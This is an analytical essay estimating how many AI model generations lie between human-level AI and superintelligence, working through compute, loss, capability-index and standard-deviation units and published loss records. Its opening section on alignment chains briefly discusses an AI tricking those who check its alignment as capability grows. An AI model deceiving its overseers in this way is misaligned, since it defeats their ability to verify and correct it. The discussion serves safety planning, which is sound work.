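# How many model generations separate human-level AI from superintelligence

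## What is being counted, and why does the count matter?

Human-level AI is a system about as capable as people across most cognitive work, though authors differ on whether the standard is the median person or the top expert. Superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to be more capable than large organisations of people. Between human-level AI and superintelligence, developers would presumably train a series of models, each more capable than the one before. The number of models in the series matters because some plans for building superintelligence safely depend on what happens each time one model replaces another.

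Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. People may not be able to align a system far more capable than they are, but they might be able to align one roughly at their own level. That system could then help align a somewhat more capable successor, which could help align the next model, and so on up to superintelligence. The safety plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both contain a version of this alignment chain.

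The alignment researcher Leo Gao frames the idea as a proof by induction. The base case is that the first AI in the chain is aligned, and the induction step is that each AI can create and align its successor. Gao thinks the base case is fairly easy if human-level AI arrives soon and closely resembles current models, which he stresses is a huge assumption. He worries more about the induction step and expects the chain to reach a model that "can build its successor but not align it".

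Gao's reason is that capability is easier to check than alignment. Anyone can test a supposed superintelligence by asking it to make a trillion dollars, and even faking the result would take great ability. To check that the same system is aligned, examiners have to tell when it is tricking them, which gets harder as the system improves. In Gao's picture, people also drop out after the first link, and from then on the outcome depends on how good model n − 1 is at aligning model n.

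The number of links is therefore the number of times the induction step has to work. More links mean more places for a flaw to enter, while fewer links mean that each model must align a successor further above itself. The basic relation is a division:

**number of generations = distance from human level to superintelligence ÷ step size**

A generation is a newly trained model that replaces its predecessor at the frontier, and the step size is the capability gained from one generation to the next. The number of generations is the distance from human level to superintelligence divided by the step size, rounded up. Both the distance and the step size are uncertain. To use invented numbers, if superintelligence lies 12 units above human level and each generation adds 3, reaching it takes 4 generations. If the distance could be anywhere from 6 to 24 units and the step size from 2 to 4, the count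 could be anywhere from 2 (6 ÷ 4, rounded up) to 12. Before rounding, a fourfold uncertainty about the distance and a twofold uncertainty about the step size combine into an eightfold uncertainty about the count.

The division also assumes equal steps. If four generations add 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, they cover 15 units, which would take fifteen generations at 1 unit each. If the first generation adds 6 units and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 12, so no number of generations would cover the 15 units.

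### Units for the distance and the step

Distance and step size must be in the same unit, and forecasters use several. The most common is effective compute, which is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as many chips as last time and finds methods that reach the same performance with a third of the operations, effective compute grows thirtyfold.

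An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a thirtyfold increase is about one and a half. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown by about one OOM a year. They multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

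Raw compute would be a poor substitute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

The efficiency term is harder to measure than the chips, partly because "algorithms" is a loose label. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different pairings of the public training recipes and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Those figures are for training runs of 10^19 operations, and the value of an improvement can depend on scale. Davidson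 (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one improvement is worth a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Combined with ten times the chips, that improvement would yield 11 times the effective compute at the small scale and 40 times at the large one.

Effective compute is an input to capability. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability grows in proportion to effective compute or whether each equal gain in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor again. Counting every order of magnitude as an equal step assumes something close to the second.

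Pretraining loss is closer to an output. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and a probability of one tenth contributes 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.904 is a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

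In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), regards progress on this measure as key to understanding progress in AI generally, and he published OpenAI's record on it since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) points out that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, which is a reason not to assume that each generation is an equal step.

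Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, above all through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. An index of test results does capture this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts the number at nearly 40. The method is that of modern IQ tests, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out its central equation:

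score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is high for a benchmark on which a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. The S-shaped function σ turns the difference between C and D into a score between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 0.5. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to all the results, so it can compare two models tested on mostly different benchmarks.

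The units of ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and there is no maximum. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) about 162. Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, whose scores are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, quotes an AECI of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, while a reply to the post gives 173 on Epoch AI's scale. Subtracting a score on one index from a score on the other would therefore show a gap of several points even for the same model.

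Loss and capability scores can even rank models in opposite orders. Kaplan sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside their AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is easily the best of the four at predicting text, but it scores 12 points below o3. Measured by loss, o1 is no improvement over GPT-4o.

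The last unit, the standard deviation (SD), comes from the study of people and measures how much a group varies. IQ tests are set to have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so a score of 130 is two SDs above the mean. If skill in a profession follows a bell curve, someone one SD above the average is better than about 84% of colleagues, and someone three SDs above is better than about 99.9%. Forecasters apply the same measure to AI, for instance by asking how many SDs a system is above the typical AI researcher. The answer depends on the comparison group, since working mathematicians differ less in mathematical skill than adults in general do. The measure is also hard to interpret beyond the human range. On a perfect bell curve for all of humanity, about eight people now alive would be six SDs or more above the mean, and probably nobody would be seven above, so a claim that some AI is twenty SDs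 above the mean extends the curve well past any person it could be checked against.

Lewis objects more generally that dividing a distance by a step makes sense only if one unit means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, as one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. He argues that no measure of AI has this property. The gap between IQ 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 because the test makers defined it that way. In ECI, equal intervals come from the choice of σ, and other curves fit the benchmark results just as well. He compares loss to human reaction time, which correlates with intelligence but isn't proportional to it. The scores are therefore useful mostly for ranking models, since a model with a higher score is probably better.

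This seems right as a point about measurement, but it weakens some counts more than others. Lewis grants that a different curve would change ECI's fine detail but leave its overall pattern much the same. A count in ECI points is therefore a usable approximation over the range where models already exist. The distance to superintelligence lies mostly outside that range, where we can only assume that the units are equally spaced.

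### Three meanings of "generation"

Even with a perfect unit, two people could count the same progress differently, because "generation" has at least three meanings in discussions of AI.

In everyday use, a model generation is a product name, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5. Companies choose the names and release dates, and neither reliably indicates how much the model has improved. Lewis imagines a laboratory with a very strong unreleased model. It could release the model all at once or spread the same improvement over a hundred small releases, so a count of products would be either 1 or 100. A count of product names also leaves out models that don't have one. Lifland notes that Anthropic has an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, about 7 points above the best model it sells.

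Engineers may instead mean a large new training run, in which the developer pretrains a model from scratch, and this gives a very different count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 onward. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss in Kaplan's figures, yet their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. Most of the gain in such cases came from later training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and makes them unnecessary. If they are right, reaching that milestone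 requires no new pretraining runs.

Forecasters often prefer to define a generation as a fixed multiple of effective compute, so the count depends on the multiple they choose. Over a hypothetical distance of 6 OOMs, there are 3 generations if each is a hundredfold increase, 6 if each is tenfold, and about 13 if each is threefold. The drawback is that crossing one of these thresholds doesn't necessarily mean that a developer trains a new model or that anyone has to align one.

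For an alignment chain, a generation should be counted when training could change the goals a model pursues. This includes a long course of reinforcement learning on an old pretrained model, but not a new name for an unchanged model or a better algorithm that nobody has used yet. This is a reason to count each newly trained model that replaces the previous one at the frontier, whichever stage of training improved it, and to state the size of each jump separately.

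### Smarter models, faster models and more copies

Not all progress in AI requires a new model generation. Genewein and colleagues distinguish more capable systems from faster ones and from a greater number of them. Faster chips can run an existing model faster, and more chips can run more copies of it. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, it would rise by a factor of 10 billion. They note that for every instance running today, there could then in principle be more instances than there are people. These would be copies of a model that the developer had already trained and aligned. Only greater capability clearly requires a new generation, and a developer can get some of that gain by letting an existing model reason for longer about each problem.

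How far extra copies of a model can replace new generations depends on the definition of superintelligence. If the standard is to outperform large organisations of people, a big enough collective of human-level systems might meet it with few or no new generations. Genewein and colleagues treat such collectives as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. The developer would still have to check how the collective behaves, since tests of a single model may not show how millions of copies act together. If the standard is one system far better than the best human at virtually every task, extra copies of a human-level model do not meet it by themselves, although they could do the research that produces the next generation.

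## How far above human ability does superintelligence lie?

The answer depends on which AI counts as human-level and which counts as superintelligent, and two of the more detailed definitions disagree about both. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best human by twice the median-to-best gap at virtually all cognitive tasks. That gap is the difference in skill between the median professional in a field and the best one. If an ideal test of skill gives the median translator 50 points and the best translator 80, the gap is 30 points, so a superintelligence would score 140.

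The project also describes a test in which the AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at that level of quality, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The "median professional" here is the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, had trained for the job. Without this rule, the standard would depend on how large a profession is and how hard it is to enter.

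Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a lower starting point, defining human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. They also use a different kind of endpoint. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, so an undated human standard would keep rising. Without that limit, the experts could in the extreme case spend part of their ten years building a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

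The distance to superintelligence depends considerably on the starting point. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is two median-to-best gaps above that milestone and three above the median professional. DeepMind starts lower still, at the median person, who isn't a trained professional in most fields. Genewein and colleagues say that an AI only at expert level across the board would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions. An AI that still had both gaps to cross on the AI Futures Project's scale would therefore be well past human level by Genewein and colleagues' definitions.

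Some writers place superintelligence much closer to human ability. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era blog post from Second Thoughts, considers AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. By that standard, an AI at top-expert level would need to improve very little to qualify.

### How much of the distance could extra copies cover?

DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence depends partly on how much work an AI can do. If "tens of thousands" of experts means 20,000, they do 200,000 years of work in ten years, and an AI that needs a tenth of the time must do the equivalent in one year.

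Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) how much labour early human-level AI might supply. He guesses that when AI first fully automates research at an AI company, the company could run 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best AI researcher in the world and working 50 times as fast as a person. He gets the 50 by multiplying factors for working all hours (3), faster thinking (5), better coordination (2) and flexible use of computing power (2), then rounding down from 60. The copies would do the work of a million researchers, five times what DeepMind's definition seems to need. Neither source makes this comparison, which assumes that the copies cooperate as well as the experts.

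Recent experiments suggest that running more copies of a model helps, but less and less. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams of agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol, six hours to reproduce existing software. On the document converter pandoc, one agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51% and 1,024 agents passed 55%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that coordination brings diminishing returns once a single agent performs well enough, which makes running many copies of an already strong model a less promising route to superintelligence.

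The most impressive result from a large team of agents is OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the group that produced it had about ten thousand agents working at once. The result is hard to interpret because human researchers chose which variant of the problem each group received and moved agents between problems, and nobody tried a single agent for comparison.

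Copies also can't fully make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that standard economic models of research treat enough weak researchers as equivalent to a strong one. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He instead models research as a range of tasks that complement one another, of which AI can do only a share α. Even with unlimited copies, research output can then reach at most

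(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers produce alone. The parameter σ measures how far extra work on one task can compensate for too little on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling works out at about 6 times human output. At 90% of the tasks it is about 370 times. Beyond that, only a more capable AI helps.

How much copies help therefore depends on which part of DeepMind's distance remains. Many copies of a median-level AI are like the first-year students, and reaching expert level from there takes better models. Once a model is at expert level in virtually everything, tens of thousands of fast copies might cover much of the remaining distance. Genewein and colleagues go further and find it hard to argue that millions or billions of much faster human-level AIs would fall short of superintelligence. They leave open how much near-identical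 copies gain from working together, since human organisations benefit from members with different specialities. On the AI Futures definition, copies cover none of the distance directly.

### From orders of magnitude to standard deviations

To express a difference in skill in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, we need an exchange rate between the two. Greenblatt proposes one while asking what 6 OOMs of progress would achieve. That is his median guess for how much progress an AI company makes in the first year after fully automating its research. A developer can trade off the number of AI copies, their speed and their quality. Greenblatt picks one plausible mix, in which each OOM brings 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and an improvement in quality, which he describes in two ways.

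One measure is rank within a profession. Each OOM improves the AI's rank by a factor of 20, like going from the 1,000th-best software engineer in the world to the 50th-best. Once the AI is the best in the world, the ranking extends to imaginary planets, so an AI that ranks ten times better than the best engineer is like the best engineer from ten Earths.

The other is the standard deviation (SD). Each OOM adds about 1.2 SDs of skill within the profession, assuming skill follows a bell curve. Greenblatt warns that 1.2 sounds too precise and that he means a bit more than 1, "with huge error bars".

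Within the human range, the two versions can be quite close. Beyond it they diverge, because each further SD on a bell curve is rarer than the last by a growing factor. His figures for a profession of 2 million people show this, with the last column calculated from the bell curve:

| SDs above the median | Position | Times rarer than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rank 1,000,000 | – |
| 1 | rank 300,000 | 3 |
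| 2 | rank 50,000 | 7 |
| 3 | rank 2,700 | 17 |
| 4 | rank 63 | 43 |
| 5 | just above the best | 110 |
| 6 | best of 500 Earths | 290 |
| 7 | best of 400,000 Earths | 770 |

A 20-fold improvement in rank adds about one SD for someone 2 SDs above the median, but only about half an SD for the best person in the field and about 0.3 SDs for an AI 10 SDs above the median. If E is the number of OOMs and a is a constant, the share of people still better than the AI shrinks as 10^(−aE) in the rank version and roughly as 10^(−(aE)²) in the SD version.

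In the worked example, the AI starts half an SD below the best human in AI research and 1 SD below the best in other research fields. Six OOMs add 7.2 SDs (6 × 1.2), so it ends up 6.7 SDs above the best human in AI research and 6.2 SDs above the best in other fields. Greenblatt rounds this to about 6 SDs above the human range. The number of copies also grows roughly a thousandfold, to 20 million, and their speed increases fourfold, to 200 times that of a person. Together they would do as much work as 4 billion people.

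To picture the gain in quality, he suggests starting with the best professional in a field, adding the gap between the median professional and the best, and then adding one more SD. The result is about 11 SDs above the median. He guesses that human variation reaches its limit at 7 to 9 SDs, so no person has ever been close.

In the rank version, six OOMs improve the AI's rank by a factor of 64 million (20^6). If it starts as the tenth-best in a field of 2 million, the bell curve then puts it about 7.4 SDs above the median. That is a gain of about 3 SDs, compared with 7.2 in the other version.

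Greenblatt prefers SDs overall, but he suspects rank is more accurate around the level of the top humans, where AI has historically advanced more slowly than the SD version predicts. Further above that level, he thinks the rank version predicts progress that is too slow. In the board game Go, for example, he expects the best program anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. The argument seems sound for Go, but a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and he has no comparable example from open-ended work.

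### How many standard deviations does each order of magnitude buy?

The figure of about 1 SD per OOM comes mainly from language models. Greenblatt converted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's percentiles on exams that people also take into SDs. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT (the American law school admission test), 0.5 on SAT reading and mathematics, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE (a test for graduate school), 1.4 on its verbal part and 1.9 on AP calculus. These gains average 1.2 SDs. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so the gain is between 0.8 and 1.2 SDs per OOM.

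Results from OpenAI's first reasoning models support a similar answer. Scores rose by about 1 SD from o1-preview to o1 and again from o1 to o3, both in competitive programming on the site Codeforces and on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds it plausible that the earlier step was about as large. But he is counting compute for reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics problems, and the two tests measure exactly those skills. The same tenfold increase may have led to smaller gains in other fields.

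Data on human brain size suggest a higher rate. People whose brains are 1 SD larger than average, or about 12% larger by volume, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 steps of 12%, and 20 × 0.3 gives 6 SDs of IQ. This treats brain volume as equivalent to training compute. If volume corresponds to model size instead, the rate falls to 3 SDs per OOM, because developers who scale up efficiently use only about half of each OOM of compute for a larger model and the rest for more data. After further adjustments, Greenblatt's range is 2 to 6 SDs per OOM.

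He rightly gives this less weight than the results from language models, because it extends a weak correlation among people whose brains differ in size by a few tens of per cent to a brain ten times the normal size. Part of the correlation may also have other causes, such as ageing, which shrinks the brain and separately lowers IQ. Still, the comparison raises his best guess somewhat, and he expects AI to move closer to the brain's rate once it is far above human level. He estimates 2 to 4 SDs per OOM from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program.

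IQ tests allow another rough estimate. On a typical question, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10% to 90% over about one OOM of effective compute. If both rises represent the same gain in ability, one OOM is worth about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs. The 90-point human range, from 3 SDs below average to 3 above, would then span about two OOMs.

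That rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because it comes from comparing single questions with whole benchmarks, which mix easy and hard questions. More direct measurements give a much lower rate. On IQ questions kept off the internet, the best AI scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or around 15 points a year. If effective compute grew by one OOM a year, that is about 1 SD per OOM. AI's abilities are uneven, which probably slows the rise of an overall score, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

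Greenblatt also describes a method that needs no exchange rate for compute. Forecasters would measure how long AI takes to get from the level of an AI company's median employee to that of its few best researchers, then extrapolate. In his example, AI takes two years to cross this gap. If the first year of fully automated research brings five ordinary years of progress, AI improves by a further 2.5 gaps (5 ÷ 2). He puts the median employee 1.5 SDs above the median of a 2-million-person field and the company's few best researchers 4.5 SDs above it, so one gap is 3 SDs and 2.5 gaps are 7.5 SDs. This is close to the 7.2 SDs from the other method, but the agreement isn't strong evidence because he chose the inputs to both calculations.

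This method also requires a correction for any help AI was already giving. Suppose AI crosses the gap in one year, while progress runs at three times its ordinary speed. The gap then equals three ordinary years of progress, so five more ordinary years would add only about 1.7 gaps.

### The distance in orders of magnitude

These pieces allow an estimate that none of the sources makes. In a field of 2 million people, the best is about 5 SDs above the median, so the median-to-best gap is about 5 SDs. The AI Futures definition therefore puts superintelligence about 10 SDs above the best human and 15 above the median professional. Dividing by the possible exchange rates gives the distance in OOMs:

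| SDs per OOM | Basis for the rate | OOMs from the best human | OOMs from the median professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exams and reasoning models | 10 | 15 |
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's best guess | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 4 | middle of the brain-size range, top of the AlphaGo Zero range | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Superintelligence is then about 2.5 to 10 OOMs away from the level of the best humans. The upper part of the range has better support because it comes from measurements of language models, while the lower part comes from analogies. The number of SDs gained per OOM could also change along the way. If it were 1.2 for the first 5 SDs and 4 for the next 5, the total would be about 5.4 OOMs.

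The gap between superintelligence and the best human grows slowly with the size of the field. The best of 10,000 people is about 3.7 SDs above the median and the best of 50 million is about 5.5, so superintelligence would be 7.4 SDs above the best human in the smaller field and 11 in the larger one.

A much bigger assumption is that skill follows a bell curve that continues far beyond any person. In the version of Greenblatt's conversion based on rank, improving from 5 to 15 standard deviations above the median would take about 34 orders of magnitude. The range of 2.5 to 10 therefore depends on his judgement that standard deviations are a better guide than rank beyond the human range.

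The figure of 10 SDs also makes sense only if we extend the bell curve as though human variation had no limit. The AI Futures Project imagines drawing endless people from the process that produced the real population, for instance from parallel Earths. It then finds the AI's percentile among them and converts that percentile into SDs. An AI 15 SDs above the median would be better than all but one person in about 3 × 10^50. But if Greenblatt is right that human variation stops at 7 to 9 SDs, no number of Earths would produce that person. An AI just past the limit would be better than 100% of possible people, which corresponds to an infinite number of SDs. Read literally, the definition would then count an AI as superintelligent when it was only 2 to 4 SDs above the best human in the field.

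On Greenblatt's numbers, AI would meet DeepMind's definition several OOMs before it met the AI Futures one. After 6 OOMs, the AI would be about 6 SDs above the best human, still about 4 SDs short of the AI Futures threshold. But its copies would do the work of 4 billion people, and he thinks that together they would vastly outcompete the whole world at cognitive tasks.

A large lead in skill also does not necessarily produce a large lead in results. Greenblatt notes that the best AI researchers get far more out of the same computing power than the median researcher at a large AI company, so greater skill probably continues to improve results for some distance beyond the human range. In other fields, being 6 SDs better than the best human might make little practical difference. Second Thoughts suggested that AI's advantage shrinks as problems become more open-ended, from an astronomical lead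 in multiplication to a smaller one in chess. When that post appeared, AI was still behind people at large software projects, so whether the pattern would continue was a guess.

### Is there a single human level to measure from?

These calculations all treat ability as one number. Critics reply that both AI and human abilities are too uneven for this. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to include or how to combine them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities and argues that there is no reason to measure machines against it. It proposes measuring how quickly an AI learns important new tasks. That might be a better measure, but nobody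 has worked out how many OOMs would separate human-level AI from superintelligence by that measure.

Even within a small part of one profession, AI can be better than experts at one skill and worse at another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models and 24 human experts design machine-learning experiments and learn from the results. On each of eight tasks, the model or person proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Yet models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude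 Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that none of 540 model submissions contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Whether AI is above or below human level at experimental research therefore depends on the part of the work. The rate of progress also depends on the measure. The models' efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

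The definitions deal with part of the objection. The AI Futures Project fixes a population of trained SAT takers, and DeepMind fixes a year of technology, which settles which humans to compare with. On the choice of tasks, Genewein and colleagues appeal to the Legg–Hutter score, an average of an agent's performance over all computable tasks that gives simpler tasks more weight. In theory, this score rises smoothly with more compute, even if an AI's results on particular tasks are uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many things already, and they argue that the exact thresholds matter little as long as human-level AI and superintelligence are far apart. Nobody can compute the score, so it supports the idea of a scale but can't be used to place a given model on it.

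Greenblatt compares AI with people across whole professions and accepts that an AI may be radically superhuman at some subtasks by the time it matches the top experts overall. He adds that an AI often has several ways to reach a goal, so a weakness in one area may not hold it back much.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) treats human ability as a range rather than a single level. It gives each person a profile of several abilities, and the range consists of every possible mixture of those profiles. This is also the range of average abilities that a firm employing only people could have. An AI is "minimal AGI" if its profile lies within the range and superintelligent if it dominates the entire range. An AI that is far better than anyone at writing code but worse than most people at judging evidence is neither.

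Of these replies, the last seems the most useful for counting generations, because it sets a clear endpoint and lets the starting point differ between abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is already 5 SDs above the best human at coding but 2 SDs below the best at choosing research problems. To be 10 SDs above the best human in both, it needs 5 more SDs in coding and 12 in choosing problems, which at 1.2 SDs per OOM is about 4 and 10 OOMs respectively. Both definitions require superiority at virtually all tasks, so the AI's weakest abilities would determine the distance.

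## How much capability does one model generation add?

The raw compute OpenAI used for training grew by an estimated two orders of magnitude (OOMs) from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-3 (2020) and 1.8 OOMs from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2023). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI has never given figures for GPT-2 or GPT-4, but outside estimates are a few times 10^21 for GPT-2 and about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

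Effective compute grew more than physical compute because algorithms improved too. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the trend that Genewein and colleagues use, it added 0.6 OOMs in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 1.3 in the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Together with the growth in physical compute, that makes the two jumps about 2.6 and 3.1 OOMs of effective compute, though this is a rough calculation that none of the sources makes.

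People took a simpler rule of thumb from this record, based on raw compute. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company, wrote that each 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute, so a whole number meant roughly a hundredfold increase, or two OOMs. But the record consists of only two jumps, and the pattern did not continue. As Mowshowitz points out, even GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 at predicting text, and another hundredfold increase should have produced a larger improvement.

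### The OpenAI and Anthropic records

All the losses Pachocki published in November 2026 come from one test set, which OpenAI drew from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month is at 0.732.

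GPT-3.5 has a perplexity of about 2.7, GPT-4 2.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra 2.1. Users found the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 dramatic, though it accounts for only about a third of the 0.23 reduction in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Progress has sped up. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it. An improvement as large as that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model is 0.029, or about two months of progress at the later rate. Another step of that size would bring OpenAI to a loss of 0.703, just above the range of 0.68 to 0.70 in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

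Some of the acceleration could be an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Newer models may do better on the test, which is made of code, because they train on more code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token isn't directly comparable when the tokens differ, so this could distort the comparison between those two models, but a change in 2024 can't explain a drop in 2026.

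Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own record. The losses and scores below come from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That article places Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic announced the model on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the table gives November:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
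| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
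| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Different tokenizers and test sets give different losses, so these losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's. AECI scores have a similar limitation. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few results connect the internal tests with the public ones.

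In the Anthropic data, similar gains in capability can come with very different changes in loss. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 AECI points higher than Fable 5, but its loss was only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 scored another 4.8 points higher, and its loss was 0.011 lower than Fable 5.1's. The unreleased model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower, presumably because Anthropic had improved the later stages of training by the time it finished Fable 5.2.

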